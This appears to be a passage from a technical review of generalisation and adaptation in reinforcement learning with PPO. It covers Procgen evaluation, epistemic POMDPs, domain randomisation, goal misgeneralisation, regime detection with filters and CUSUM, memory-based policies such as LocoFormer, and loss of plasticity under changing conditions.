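A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero between its training and test returns, because it does equally badly in both settings. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging a policy first by its return in the test contexts and using the gap only as a supplement.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared PPO with a random policy on the same levels. After 8 million training steps on 200 levels, PPO was clearly better than random on new levels in five of eight games. In Heist, a game about collecting keys and opening locks, PPO averaged 2.88 on new levels and the random policy averaged 3.15. Training for 25 million steps raised PPO's return on the training levels to 6.94, about twice the random policy's, but did not raise its return on new ones. These training runs were short compared with the 200 million steps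 of the original Procgen experiments, so the results don't show the best that PPO can do.

Keshari also found that a frozen policy's return can depend heavily on whether the program samples from the policy's action probabilities or always takes the most probable action. In Miner, a digging game, sampling gave a return of 5.93 on new levels, about five times the random policy's 1.17. With the same weights, always taking the most probable action gave only 0.60. In Fruitbot, the most probable action did better, with a return of 25.79 compared with 22.89 for sampling. A reported return is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also states how the program chose actions. Of eleven published Procgen codebases that test on new levels, Keshari found that nine sample without any explicit choice in the evaluation code.

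Researchers still use the 200-level test to compare new methods with PPO. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports that a form of Q-learning earned higher returns than PPO on new levels in most games.

A new Procgen seed changes the layout, the appearance and the placement of objects all at once, so a Procgen score doesn't show which kinds of change a policy can handle. Kirk and colleagues concluded that such benchmarks need factors that experimenters can vary separately. They also found that researchers had studied changes in appearance and starting state much more than changes in dynamics, and had barely studied changes in reward. *Before We Adapt* (2026) varies the physics and the form of the observations in a controlled way to find out which limits reuse, but it tests agents that learn a predictive model of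 the world, not PPO. High scores on new Procgen levels are therefore weak evidence that a policy would still work if friction changed, and no evidence that it would work if the reward were reversed.

### Why a fully visible task can still be partly unknown

Training on more contexts helps, but Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that standard training also optimizes the wrong objective when contexts are few.

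Suppose a robot has to open doors, some by pushing and others by pulling. It loses 1 point for each failed try, and the episode ends when the door opens. After practising on 200 doors, the robot recognises each of them and always opens it on the first try. It then meets a new door. Based on what it has learned, there is a 0.8 probability that the door needs a push and a 0.2 probability that it needs a pull.

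| Behaviour at the new door | Expected number of failed tries |
|---|---|
| Push every time, giving up after 100 tries | 20 |
| Push with probability 0.8 on each try | 1.0 |
| Push with probability 2/3 on each try | 0.8 |
| Push once, then pull if that fails | 0.2 |

Pushing every time works very badly because one time in five the robot pushes a "pull" door 100 times. The best behaviour uses the result of the first try. If the robot cannot remember that result, it should choose randomly. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best probabilities are proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2, so the robot should push with probability 2/3 and pull with probability 1/3.

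None of this matters on the training doors, because the robot has no uncertainty about them. Its first try always works, so a plan for failure never earns any reward and PPO does not reinforce one.

Ghosh and colleagues model this problem as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state. The training data are consistent with many possible environments, each with some probability. At test time, the agent is in one of them without knowing which, even if it can see that environment's full current state. They call this an epistemic POMDP because the hidden part is a gap in the agent's knowledge. They prove that a policy's expected test return equals its return in this POMDP, provided that the probabilities assumed before training were right. The best policy generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory generally randomizes its actions.

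The best action can even be one that is inferior in every possible environment. In their example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map, which works perfectly in every zoo it trained in, or look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time anywhere. Reading the map correctly is better in every zoo. But if the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps, it will do better in a new zoo by looking through the windows.

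Ghosh and colleagues trained four PPO policies on overlapping random samples of the 200 Procgen levels and penalised them for disagreeing. The combined policy keeps an action likely if any of the four favours it. On new levels it beat ordinary PPO in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, ordinary PPO's return on new mazes fell during training until it was below the untrained policy's, but the combined policy avoided this. Four policies trained without the penalty also beat ordinary PPO, but by less, so part of the gain came from combining several policies.

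This could explain why sampling rescued PPO in Miner: a policy that always takes its most probable action may repeat the same failure until time runs out. Keshari considers this plausible but did not isolate it. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues found that extra randomness from a larger entropy bonus improved success on new levels more than standard remedies for overfitting did. Randomness is a crude remedy, however. The door robot should hesitate only at unfamiliar doors, but an entropy bonus encourages it to hesitate at all of them, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that such general-purpose randomness can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. (The next section covers policies that use memory instead.)

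### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation widens the training distribution on purpose. With PPO it works as follows:

1. Engineers choose which properties of the simulator to vary, such as friction, mass or sensor delay, and a range for each.
2. At the start of an episode, the simulator draws a value for each property and keeps it until the episode ends. The policy usually does not see these values, because a real robot could not measure them.
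3. PPO collects a batch that covers many draws and updates the policy on all of it, so the update favours actions that work well on average across the range.
4. The simulator makes fresh draws for the next batch. When training ends, the engineers freeze the policy.

Nobody has to know the exact friction of the real floor, as long as it behaves like some value in the range.

Suppose a gripper earns 10 points for lifting an object and loses 1 point per newton of grip. It sets its grip in advance and cannot feel an object slipping. If every training object needs 1 newton, it will learn to use a grip of 1 newton. If the objects need anything from 1 to 3 newtons, with every value equally likely, the best fixed grip is 3 newtons.

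| Grip the object needs | Return after training on 1 newton only | Return after training on 1 to 3 newtons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 newton | 9 | 7 |
| 3 newtons | −1 | 7 |
| 4 newtons | −1 | −3 |

The randomised policy loses 2 points on the easiest objects and gains 8 on the hardest ones in its range. It fails outside that range, and its stronger grip makes the failure worse. Widening the range to 6 newtons would cover more objects but cut the return on each to 4.

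How much reward a policy loses by covering a range of conditions depends on whether one behaviour works in all of them. In the two-regime example, no single behaviour works in both, so a policy that cannot tell the two equally common regimes apart earns an average of 0, while a specialist earns 1 in regime A.

The drop in training performance from adding levels also depends on the network. In the CoinRun table, the small network's success on its own training levels fell from 99.5% with 100 levels to 90.9% with unlimited levels, while the larger network's fell by little more than 1 point. In many Procgen games, however, Cobbe and colleagues found that returns on the training levels rose as they added levels beyond a certain number, probably because easy levels prepared the policy for hard ones.

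*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares domain randomisation with ordinary PPO on four simulated robot tasks. PPO trained in a single fixed environment did well there but poorly in unseen ones, and randomisation improved the results. Another method, which adjusts the reward during training, did better than randomisation on two tasks and worse on the other two. Ordinary PPO had less total training than this method, which may explain part of PPO's disadvantage.

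Randomisation relies on engineers anticipating the conditions before deployment. Behdin and colleagues object that a real robot keeps wearing down after training ends, so its dynamics may eventually fall outside any range chosen in advance.

A frozen policy can fail in rare conditions even when they are within the training range. If 95% of the gripper's training objects need 1 newton and 5% need 3, gripping with 1 newton earns an average of 8.5 and gripping with 3 earns 7. PPO will learn to grip with 1 newton, which maximizes its average training return but drops the heavy objects.

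### The right skills and the wrong goal

A policy can also fail less obviously than the gripper does, by keeping its skills in a new context but using them to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO on CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it with the coin placed at random. The policy still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so nothing had taught the policy to prefer the coin.

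Other experiments gave similar results. A policy trained to reach cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A third was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and rewarded only for opening chests. In mazes with more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

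PPO's critic and policy can learn different wrong goals. In CoinRun, the critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the policy ran straight through it in all 114 cases, away from the positions its critic valued most. Training resumed after such a shift would start with both errors, and the critic's values would at first skew the updates.

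Average return does not show which goal a policy has learned. The right and wrong goals produce the same return during training, and the fall in return after the shift has many possible causes. In an experiment described in *CoinRun* (2023), a policy trained with the coin at the end of the level still got 59.13% of randomly placed coins, but it ran past coins that were not in its way. A baseline agent got 55.50%, and the small difference may come from the trained policy's better avoidance of monsters and lava. A policy that sought every coin but often died on the way could have the same average. That policy would need more practice with obstacles, whereas the one that ran past coins would need training with coins in other places. Telling them apart requires a record of where the policy goes as well as its return.

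Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a policy trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to find coins anywhere. The maze policy, however, relied on location until the cheese's position had varied over quite a large region.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a policy can learn the wrong goal when few training levels penalise it. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and only 1% of training levels penalise the wrong goal, a policy that always pursues it loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may therefore stop at that policy. In the paper's grid worlds, PPO with domain randomisation learned the wrong goal until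 levels that penalised it made up about 10% of training in two tasks and about 1% in the third.

Their remedy is to train on the levels where the policy's regret is highest. Regret is the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return on that level. If a mouse keeps running to an empty corner, levels with the cheese elsewhere have high regret and come up more often. In the task with cheese in a corner, every version of this method learned the right goal when telling levels made up 1% of the original distribution. But the training program has to estimate the best possible return, and in the task with keys and chests its estimates were so poor that one version did worse than plain domain randomisation. The methods also struggled when telling levels were very rare. If the original distribution contained none, training could reach them only if the program could create them by editing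 other levels.

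## Can a policy adjust to a new regime without changing its weights?

A frozen policy could handle both regimes in the two-regime example if its input included the current regime, but the regime has to be inferred from recent data. Engineers can build a separate detector and pass its estimate to the policy, or train a policy with memory to infer the regime on its own.

### Estimating the regime with a filter

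In the original two-regime example, a single reward of −1 reveals the switch. Real outcomes are usually noisier. Suppose an outcome is good with probability 0.6 in regime A and 0.4 in regime B. One bad outcome is then very weak evidence of a switch, but a long stretch of mostly bad outcomes is strong evidence.

A hidden Markov filter adds up this evidence. It assumes that an unobserved regime switches at random with known probabilities, and it maintains a belief $b_t(k)$, which is the probability that regime $k$ is in force given everything observed so far. Macrì, Jaimungal and Lillo (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information*, set out the two steps of each update. The filter first allows for a possible switch since the last observation:

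$$\hat{b}_t(k) = \sum_j b_{t-1}(j)\, H_{jk}$$

Here $H_{jk}$ is the probability of moving from regime $j$ to regime $k$ in one step. The filter then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation $x_t$, which has probability $\ell_k(x_t)$ in regime $k$:

$$b_t(k) = \frac{\ell_k(x_t)\,\hat{b}_t(k)}{\sum_m \ell_m(x_t)\,\hat{b}_t(m)}$$

Suppose the regime has just changed to B, but the filter's belief in B is only 1%. Ignoring the chance of a further switch at each step, every bad outcome multiplies the odds of B by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every good outcome divides them by 1.5. One bad outcome raises the belief only from 1% to 1.5%. Because 60% of outcomes in B are bad, the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of

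$$0.6 \ln 1.5 - 0.4 \ln 1.5 \approx 0.081$$

per observation. It starts at $\ln(1/99) \approx -4.60$ and has to reach 0 for even odds, which takes about 57 observations at this average rate. Individual runs vary a lot, with a standard deviation of nearly 40 observations.

If a good outcome earns 1 point and a bad one loses 1, following gains an average of 0.2 points in A and loses an average of 0.2 in B. So the policy should stop following once the probability it assigns to B passes 50%. By then, the delay has lost it about 11 points.

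Without the switching step, a filter that started at even odds and received 500 observations from A would need about 500 more from B to return to even odds. If the filter instead allows a 1% chance of a switch at each step, its belief in B never falls below about 2%, however many good outcomes arrive.

A filter also divides all its belief among the regimes in its model. If a new regime C produces good outcomes half the time, the evidence favours neither A nor B, and the belief fluctuates between them without indicating that both are wrong.

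### Slow alarms and false alarms

Some systems need a yes-or-no alarm instead of a belief. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe a standard change-point test called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold:

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\ W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{\ell_B(x_n)}{\ell_A(x_n)}\right)$$

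In the example, each bad outcome raises the score by one notch (0.405) and each good outcome lowers it by one notch. The score cannot fall below zero, so a long spell in A doesn't delay the alarm after a switch. A lower threshold detects the switch sooner but causes more false alarms. The table gives exact averages for this example, assuming the score is zero when the switch happens.

| Threshold | Observations until a false alarm in A | Observations until the alarm after a switch to B |
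|---|---|---|
| 6 notches | 126 | 21 |
| 11 notches | 1,227 | 45 |
| 16 notches | 9,758 | 70 |

The time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) sets out for CUSUM in general. The delay is approximately the threshold divided by the average evidence per observation, which is 0.081 here. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore costs about 28 more observations of delay. (This approximation is good for comparing thresholds but poor for absolute delays. For one false alarm per 1,000 observations it gives 85, about twice the true figure.)

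No threshold works well if regimes are short. If each regime lasts 50 observations and the detection delay is 45, only 5 observations remain in which the policy can respond to the change.

An alarm can trigger a switch to a different frozen policy or new training (covered in a later section). Real changes are often gradual, with no single moment to detect, but this may matter less than expected. *DARLING* (2026), which concerns detectors that restart learning, cites experiments on one-step decision problems in which methods designed for abrupt changes handled gradual change better than methods tuned for it.

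CUSUM also assumes that the change affects the data. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) describes a robot with a weakened motor that its current task never uses. The robot's data have the same distribution as before, so no passive detector can find the fault, however long it runs. Similarly, "stay out" gives no information about the regime in the two-regime example.

Their remedy is to make a few deliberate test movements before the next task arrives. The program uses these to locate the weak motor and estimate its remaining strength, then scales the policy's commands without changing its weights. A motor known to be at half strength gets twice the command. If the motor is equally likely to be at full or half strength, a multiplier of 1.2 minimizes the expected squared error in the delivered force. The method also calculates a cautious lower estimate of the return for each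 possible task, and uses a safe fallback policy if that estimate is too low.

### Passing the belief to a trading policy

The policy can take the belief as another input. If the filter's assumptions are right, the belief summarises everything in the history that matters for predicting the hidden regime, so the problem becomes an ordinary MDP whose state includes the belief.

Macrì and colleagues tested this in a simulated market. A price signal reverted to a long-run level, which switched at random among 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 about once every 50 steps. Each agent could hold any position from −10 to 10 units and paid a fee on each trade. The agents learned with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm, so the results are not direct evidence about PPO. Every agent observed the signal and its own position, but the agents differed in what other information they received.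 Each reward below is an average over 500 test episodes of 2,000 steps.

| Extra information | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 8.82 |
| A forecast of the next price | 8.69 |
| The memory of a recurrent network | 15.70 |
| Estimated probability of each regime | 25.65 |
| The true regime | 110.17 |

Giving the agent regime probabilities nearly tripled its reward compared with giving it no extra information, while giving it a price forecast did not help. The forecast is a single number, so it discards the uncertainty about the regime. The agent with probabilities still earned less than a quarter of what the agent with the true regime earned. When the signal's volatility and speed of return also switched at random, the average reward of the agent with probabilities fell to 4.52.

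A recurrent network, trained on the simulator's true regime labels, estimated the probabilities from the last 10 prices. Its estimates were close to those of the exact filter, so estimation error probably doesn't account for most of the remaining gap. The researchers did not report results for a trader that used the exact filter's probabilities, which would have settled this. The network's estimates were most accurate with 20 past prices and got worse with 50 or 100.

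Macrì and colleagues then traded a combination of Intel shares and a semiconductor fund, using one price per second. They trained on several days of data and tested on one day, 5 September 2025. The agent with regime probabilities made 1.30 in the study's normalised units. A rule that assumed one fixed long-run level lost 0.15, and a rule that bought when the price was below its recent average lost 0.17.

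This is very weak evidence of an advantage in real markets. The agent's average reward per step was 1.07 basis points with a standard error of 0.93, which is not clearly different from zero. The researchers estimated that regimes lasted about 5,000 seconds on average, so the test would have contained only about three switches. They call the study a proof of concept.

### Switching between expert policies

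A system can also keep several frozen policies and choose which one acts, instead of using one policy that takes the belief as an input. Asadi and Safabakhsh (2026), in *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching*, did this with five portfolio policies, one of them trained with PPO. Their system converts the last 22 trading days into a list of numbers and finds the three most similar periods in its records. It then looks up how each policy performed over the five days after those periods. A large language model uses this evidence to pick the policy that sets the portfolio.

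The table compares the cumulative returns of the switcher, a rule that picks whichever expert did best over the last five days, and a baseline labeled "the best fixed expert". It also includes the returns reported for individual experts.

| Market | Switcher | Best over last five days | "Best fixed expert" | Highest-earning single expert | PPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 71% | 69% | 68% | 76.2% | 60.5% |
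| Stocks | 34% | 33% | 26% | 38.2% | 33.4% |
| Foreign exchange | 4.3% | −0.4% | 3.2% | 4.3% | 4.1% |

The switcher beat both baselines in every market. However, the "best fixed expert" figures don't match any individual expert's results. In stocks, all five experts earned more on their own than the 26% reported for the best of them. The highest-earning single expert also beat the switcher in cryptocurrency and stocks.

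Results were similar on the Sharpe ratio, which compares average return with its variability. The switcher scored 1.73 in cryptocurrency, 0.96 in stocks and 0.88 in foreign exchange, while the best single expert in each market scored 1.74, 0.96 and 0.88. At best, the switcher matched the top expert without anyone knowing in advance which expert that would be, and with one run per market, even that could be luck. The result also depended on the language model. With a different model of similar size, the stock return fell to 25.1% and the foreign exchange return to −0.3%.

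Choosing the expert by its returns over the last five days did well in stocks but lost money in foreign exchange. Returns over so short a period are mostly noise, so this rule resembles a detector with a very low threshold. Asadi and Safabakhsh suggest replacing the current expert only when another's estimated advantage exceeds a margin. If every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, a margin of $2\epsilon$ guarantees that no switch is to a worse expert. But the guarantee requires a bound on the largest error, and they measured only the average, about 11% in validation. A wide margin also delays useful switches.

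### Policies that learn to infer the change

Both approaches so far need someone to build the detector or define the evidence for switching. The alternative is to give the policy a memory that it learns to use during training. The memory may be a recurrent network's internal state, updated at every step, or a stretch of recent experience that a transformer takes directly as input. Either way, the weights stay fixed while the memory's contents change.

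Yan Duan and colleagues introduced RL-squared, an early version of this idea, in 2016. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) uses the same type of training with PPO. The program draws a task at random and runs several episodes of it. The policy keeps its memory when the environment resets between episodes. PPO then adjusts the weights to increase the total return over all the episodes, so the policy does better if it uses the early ones to identify the task.

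Suppose each task is regime A or B with equal probability and lasts for ten one-step episodes. A policy without memory earns at most 0 on average. A policy with memory can follow once, continue if it gets +1, and stay out if it gets −1. It earns 10 in A and −1 in B, for an average of 4.5.

But this training never includes a switch partway through a task, so after a single reward of −1 the best behaviour is to stay out until the task ends. If the same policy runs in a live environment where A returns, it will not have learned to try "follow" again.

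A policy trained with regime switches can learn to test whether A has returned, because testing then raises its training return. If the regime changes with probability 0.05 after each episode, there is about a 20% chance that A is back five episodes after a −1. A failed test loses 1 point, and a successful one gains a net 19 points on average by the time the next −1 arrives. Testing therefore gains about 3 points on average, compared with 0 for staying out.

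Rapid motor adaptation, which Ashish Kumar and colleagues introduced for walking robots in 2021, trains a separate network to infer the current conditions. In simulation, a base policy first learns to walk with access to a compressed description of properties such as friction and the robot's load. The inference network then learns to estimate that description from recent states and actions, using the simulator's true values as targets. On the real robot, the inference network supplies the estimate, and neither network's weights change. Like Macrì and colleagues' regime estimator, the inference network needs training labels that are available in a simulator but not in market data.

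### One policy for many robots

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) took the RL-squared approach much further. It used PPO with wide domain randomisation to train a single transformer policy on about 100,000 randomly generated two- and four-legged robots, some with wheels. The policy's memory covers up to 18 seconds and continues across falls, whereas earlier walking policies typically used a few hundred milliseconds of history.

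In simulation, LocoFormer controlled ten robot models that were not in its training set and was scored from 0 to 1 on progress towards a goal. It averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Policies trained specifically for each robot averaged 0.99. A recurrent network trained in the same way as LocoFormer averaged only 0.37, so memory alone is not enough. Another transformer, with a short memory, averaged 0.78 even though it received each robot's exact dimensions.

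The team also changed real robots while they were moving. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward but was walking on three legs within two to three seconds, although training had included no three-legged robots. When they locked the wheels of another robot, it switched to walking, and it went back to rolling once the wheels were unlocked. These demonstrations show that a frozen policy can adjust to an abrupt change and to the return of an old regime, but they don't show how reliably, because they come without success counts.

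Training LocoFormer to adapt this way took about 500 times as much computation as training a policy for a single robot. LocoFormer can also adapt only to changes in the robot's body and surroundings. Its memory contains states and actions but not rewards, so it could not detect a change that affected only the reward.

### When old experience misleads

A memory that helps a policy in a stable environment can hurt it after the regime changes. In a July 2026 survey of policies that adapt through recent experience while their weights stay fixed, Run and Ding argue that the central problem is deciding which parts of that experience still apply. They call the experience available to the policy its context.

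Abrupt, gradual and recurring changes put different demands on the context. After an abrupt change, the main danger is that old successes outweigh new failures, because the context may hold dozens of examples in which "follow" earned a good reward and only a few in which it did not. Under gradual change, old outcomes slowly become less useful. When regimes recur, some systems search a store of past experience, but they may retrieve a situation that looks similar even though its rewards followed different rules.

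A longer context makes a policy less likely to mistake chance for a regime change, but slower to respond to a real one. Choosing an alarm threshold involves the same trade-off. In the example with good-outcome probabilities of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, suppose a policy follows unless most outcomes in its context are bad. After a switch from A to B, a context of 100 outcomes must include about 50 from B before the expected numbers of good and bad outcomes are equal, while a context of 20 needs only about 10. But during a stable spell in A, most outcomes in the shorter context are bad 13% of the time, compared with about 2% for the longer one.

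Training can find a suitable rate of forgetting. In *Learning to Adapt*, Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026) studied transformers that predict a drifting quantity from examples. Versions with a gate that can reduce the influence of older inputs learned to favour recent ones and made smaller errors. The task had no actions or rewards, so the result supports the mechanism but is weak evidence of how well a PPO policy would do. A rate learned from slow drift would presumably be too low if the drift became much faster.

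The same limit applies to all the memory-based policies here. Training reinforces whatever inference works on the changes it includes, but that inference may not work on a very different change. Run and Ding warn that a policy trained on histories from stable tasks may learn to keep relying on whatever earned high rewards earlier. LocoFormer's three-legged walk shows that a policy can adapt to a change that isn't identical to those in training, but LocoFormer was trained on an enormous variety of bodies, all with the same basic goal of moving as commanded.

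An evaluation program can hide this weakness by clearing the policy's memory at every switch, because the policy then never has to deal with outdated experience. Run and Ding recommend including at least one test in which the policy should discard old experience and another in which it should recover it. A policy that uses only the latest outcomes can pass the first test, and one that keeps everything may pass the second, but neither is likely to pass both.

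## Why can PPO get worse at learning after repeated changes?

A policy that adapts with fixed weights will eventually encounter a change that its training did not prepare it for, and then its weights have to be updated. PPO can keep updating them as long as data arrive, but a network that PPO has trained for a long time often learns a new task worse than one that starts from random weights.

### Loss of plasticity and forgetting

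Two problems can lower a policy's return after a series of changes. One is loss of plasticity, where earlier training leaves the network less able to learn something new. The other is forgetting, where training on a new regime lowers performance on an old one.

Suppose PPO trains a walking robot on a dry floor until its return is 90, then trains it on ice. When the robot goes back to the dry floor, its return is only 30, so it has forgotten some of what it learned there. If more training brings the return back to 90 as quickly as a new network would reach it, the network's plasticity is intact. If the return levels off at 60, while a new network reaches 90 with the same amount of training, the old network has also lost plasticity.

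The comparison with a new network matters because a low return may just mean that the regime is harder. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) uses this comparison to define plasticity loss. A network has lost plasticity if it learns a second task worse after training on a first task than if it had trained only on the second.

A more direct measure is to give a copy of the network a small artificial task. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, take the network's current outputs, add a random offset to each, and train the copy to produce the shifted outputs. Plasticity is the fraction of the error that a fixed number of training steps removes:

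$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. The score doesn't depend on how hard the current regime is. However, it measures how well the network can fit arbitrary targets, and a network that fits them well may still fail to find a better policy.

### An ant on a changing floor

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known demonstration of this problem with PPO. The policy controls a simulated ant-like robot by setting the torque at each of its eight joints. The reward increases with forward distance and decreases with the size of the actions. Every 2 million steps, the friction between the ant's feet and the floor changes abruptly. The fastest way to walk depends on the friction, so the ant has to relearn its gait each time.

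Over 100 runs, standard PPO did well for the first 2 million steps, then got steadily worse as the friction kept changing. Retuning the Adam optimizer made the decline less severe, but returns still fell substantially after the first two changes. Two other versions of PPO, described below, largely kept their ability to adapt, with returns that dropped at each change and then recovered.

Dohare and colleagues also trained the ant for 50 million steps with constant friction. Standard PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode.

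PPO can therefore lose its ability to learn even when the environment never changes. The policy changes during training, which changes the states it visits and the returns its critic has to predict, so the network is always fitting new data. In the first experiment, friction first changed at 2 million steps, shortly before PPO would have started to collapse anyway, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline the friction changes caused.

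The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. The same researchers trained image classifiers on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. The networks got up to 88% of test images right in early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

### What changes inside the network

Dohare and colleagues found that as PPO collapsed, most units in the ant's networks became dormant, the rank of the units' outputs fell, and the weights kept growing.

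A typical unit in such a network calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger. If the weights shift so far that the sum is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. A small change to its weights would not change the output, so the gradient is also zero and training no longer changes the unit. It can recover only if something else changes its inputs or weights.

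Rank measures how many independent signals a layer passes on. A layer may have 256 active units, but if they all rise and fall together, the next layer receives only one signal. A new regime may then require a distinction that the layer no longer makes.

Large weights slow learning down, because a step of a given size changes a large weight by a smaller proportion. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, express this as an effective learning rate. If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the weights, the effective rate is

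$$\tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert} \ \text{ for Adam}, \qquad \tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2} \ \text{ for plain gradient descent}$$

If the weights grow to five times their original size, Adam's effective learning rate falls to a fifth, although the setting in the program is the same. (The formulas are exact only for networks whose output stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by a constant. For other networks they are a rough guide.)

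These changes tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them harms learning. Juliani and Ash compared several versions of PPO on a small maze task and found that larger weights and more dead units were both associated with a greater loss of performance. When they included five measures in one statistical model, weight size still predicted performance on the training mazes, but the number of dead units did not. On new mazes, only the number of dead units predicted performance. They note that these results do not establish a cause.

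### Smaller weights and fresh units

The simplest remedy is L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. It prevented the collapse on the ant task, but Dohare and colleagues found that it made the weights too small for the policy to commit to good behaviour.

Their own remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few of the least useful units as training goes on. It keeps a running score for each unit $i$:

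$$u_i \leftarrow \eta_u\, u_i + (1-\eta_u)\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output, $w_{ik}$ is the weight from it to unit $k$ in the next layer, and $\eta_u$ sets how slowly the score changes. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if its weights to the next layer are small. At each step, the program gives new random weights to a tiny fraction of the eligible units, starting with the lowest-scoring. Units too new to have proved useful are not eligible. At a replacement rate of 0.0001 per step, the program would replace about one unit every ten steps in a layer with 1,024 eligible units.

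Continual backpropagation with a slight L2 penalty did better overall on the ant task than L2 alone. Without the penalty, its results depended heavily on the settings. Dohare and colleagues concluded that networks need a continuing source of randomness to stay plastic, and that gradient descent does not provide it.

### When exploration noise disappears

In 2026, Grieco and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the ant. The ant's policy is Gaussian, meaning that the network outputs an average action $\mu$ and the program adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. PPO usually learns $\sigma$ along with the weights. The noise tends to shrink during training, and as it does, PPO's gradients grow at least in proportion to $1/\sigma$ and the curvature of its objective in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$.

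The case of a single action shows where these powers come from. The logarithm of the action's probability density is

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = -\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log\sigma + \text{constant}$$

For a Gaussian policy with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-probability of an action $a$ has slope $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$ with respect to $\mu$. A typical action lands about $\sigma$ away from $\mu$, so the slope typically has size about $1/\sigma$. The second derivative is $-1/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.1, typical gradients become 10 times larger and the curvature becomes 100 times larger. Gradient descent generally becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so the largest safe learning rate falls by a factor of 100.

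The distance $\mu$ can move before reaching PPO's clipping boundary also shrinks with $\sigma$. For an action one standard deviation above $\mu$, the probability ratio reaches 1.2 once $\mu$ has moved by about $0.2\sigma$, which is 0.2 when $\sigma$ is 1 but only 0.02 when $\sigma$ is 0.1. An optimizer step that was harmless early in training can therefore go far past the boundary later.

To check the mathematics, Grieco and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets and reset $\sigma$ to its starting value every 500 iterations, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Between resets, the gradients grew roughly as $1/\sigma$ raised to a power slightly above 1, and the curvature grew roughly as $1/\sigma^2$, as the theory predicts.

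They then repeated the experiment with the ant and recorded $\sigma$ in 100 runs. In standard PPO, $\sigma$ collapsed along with the return. L2 regularisation and continual backpropagation, the remedies that prevented the fall in return, also kept $\sigma$ from collapsing.

Next, they took the values of $\sigma$ over time from the runs with retuned Adam and L2 regularisation and imposed them on standard PPO. Standard PPO then did about as well as the regularised version, even though its weights were not penalised. This is strong evidence that, on this task, L2 regularisation works mainly by keeping the policy's actions noisy.

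In another test, they let $\sigma$ shrink as it does in standard PPO but reduced the learning rate in proportion to $\sigma^2$. This prevented the collapse, but returns levelled off slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the methods that kept adapting. Unstable updates are therefore only part of the problem. A policy with very little noise also tries few new movements, so it may never find the gait that suits the new floor, even if its network can still learn well. Dohare and colleagues acknowledged in their own paper that, in reinforcement learning, a learner's ability to learn is hard to separate from its ability to collect informative data.

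How the ants were scored also affected the results. The 2024 comparison used noisy policies, and the methods produce different amounts of noise. When Grieco and colleagues ran the final policies without noise, L2 regularisation and standard PPO with the matched $\sigma$ did equally well, but continual backpropagation scored 20% lower. Its apparent advantage over L2 may therefore have come from the noise rather than a better underlying gait.

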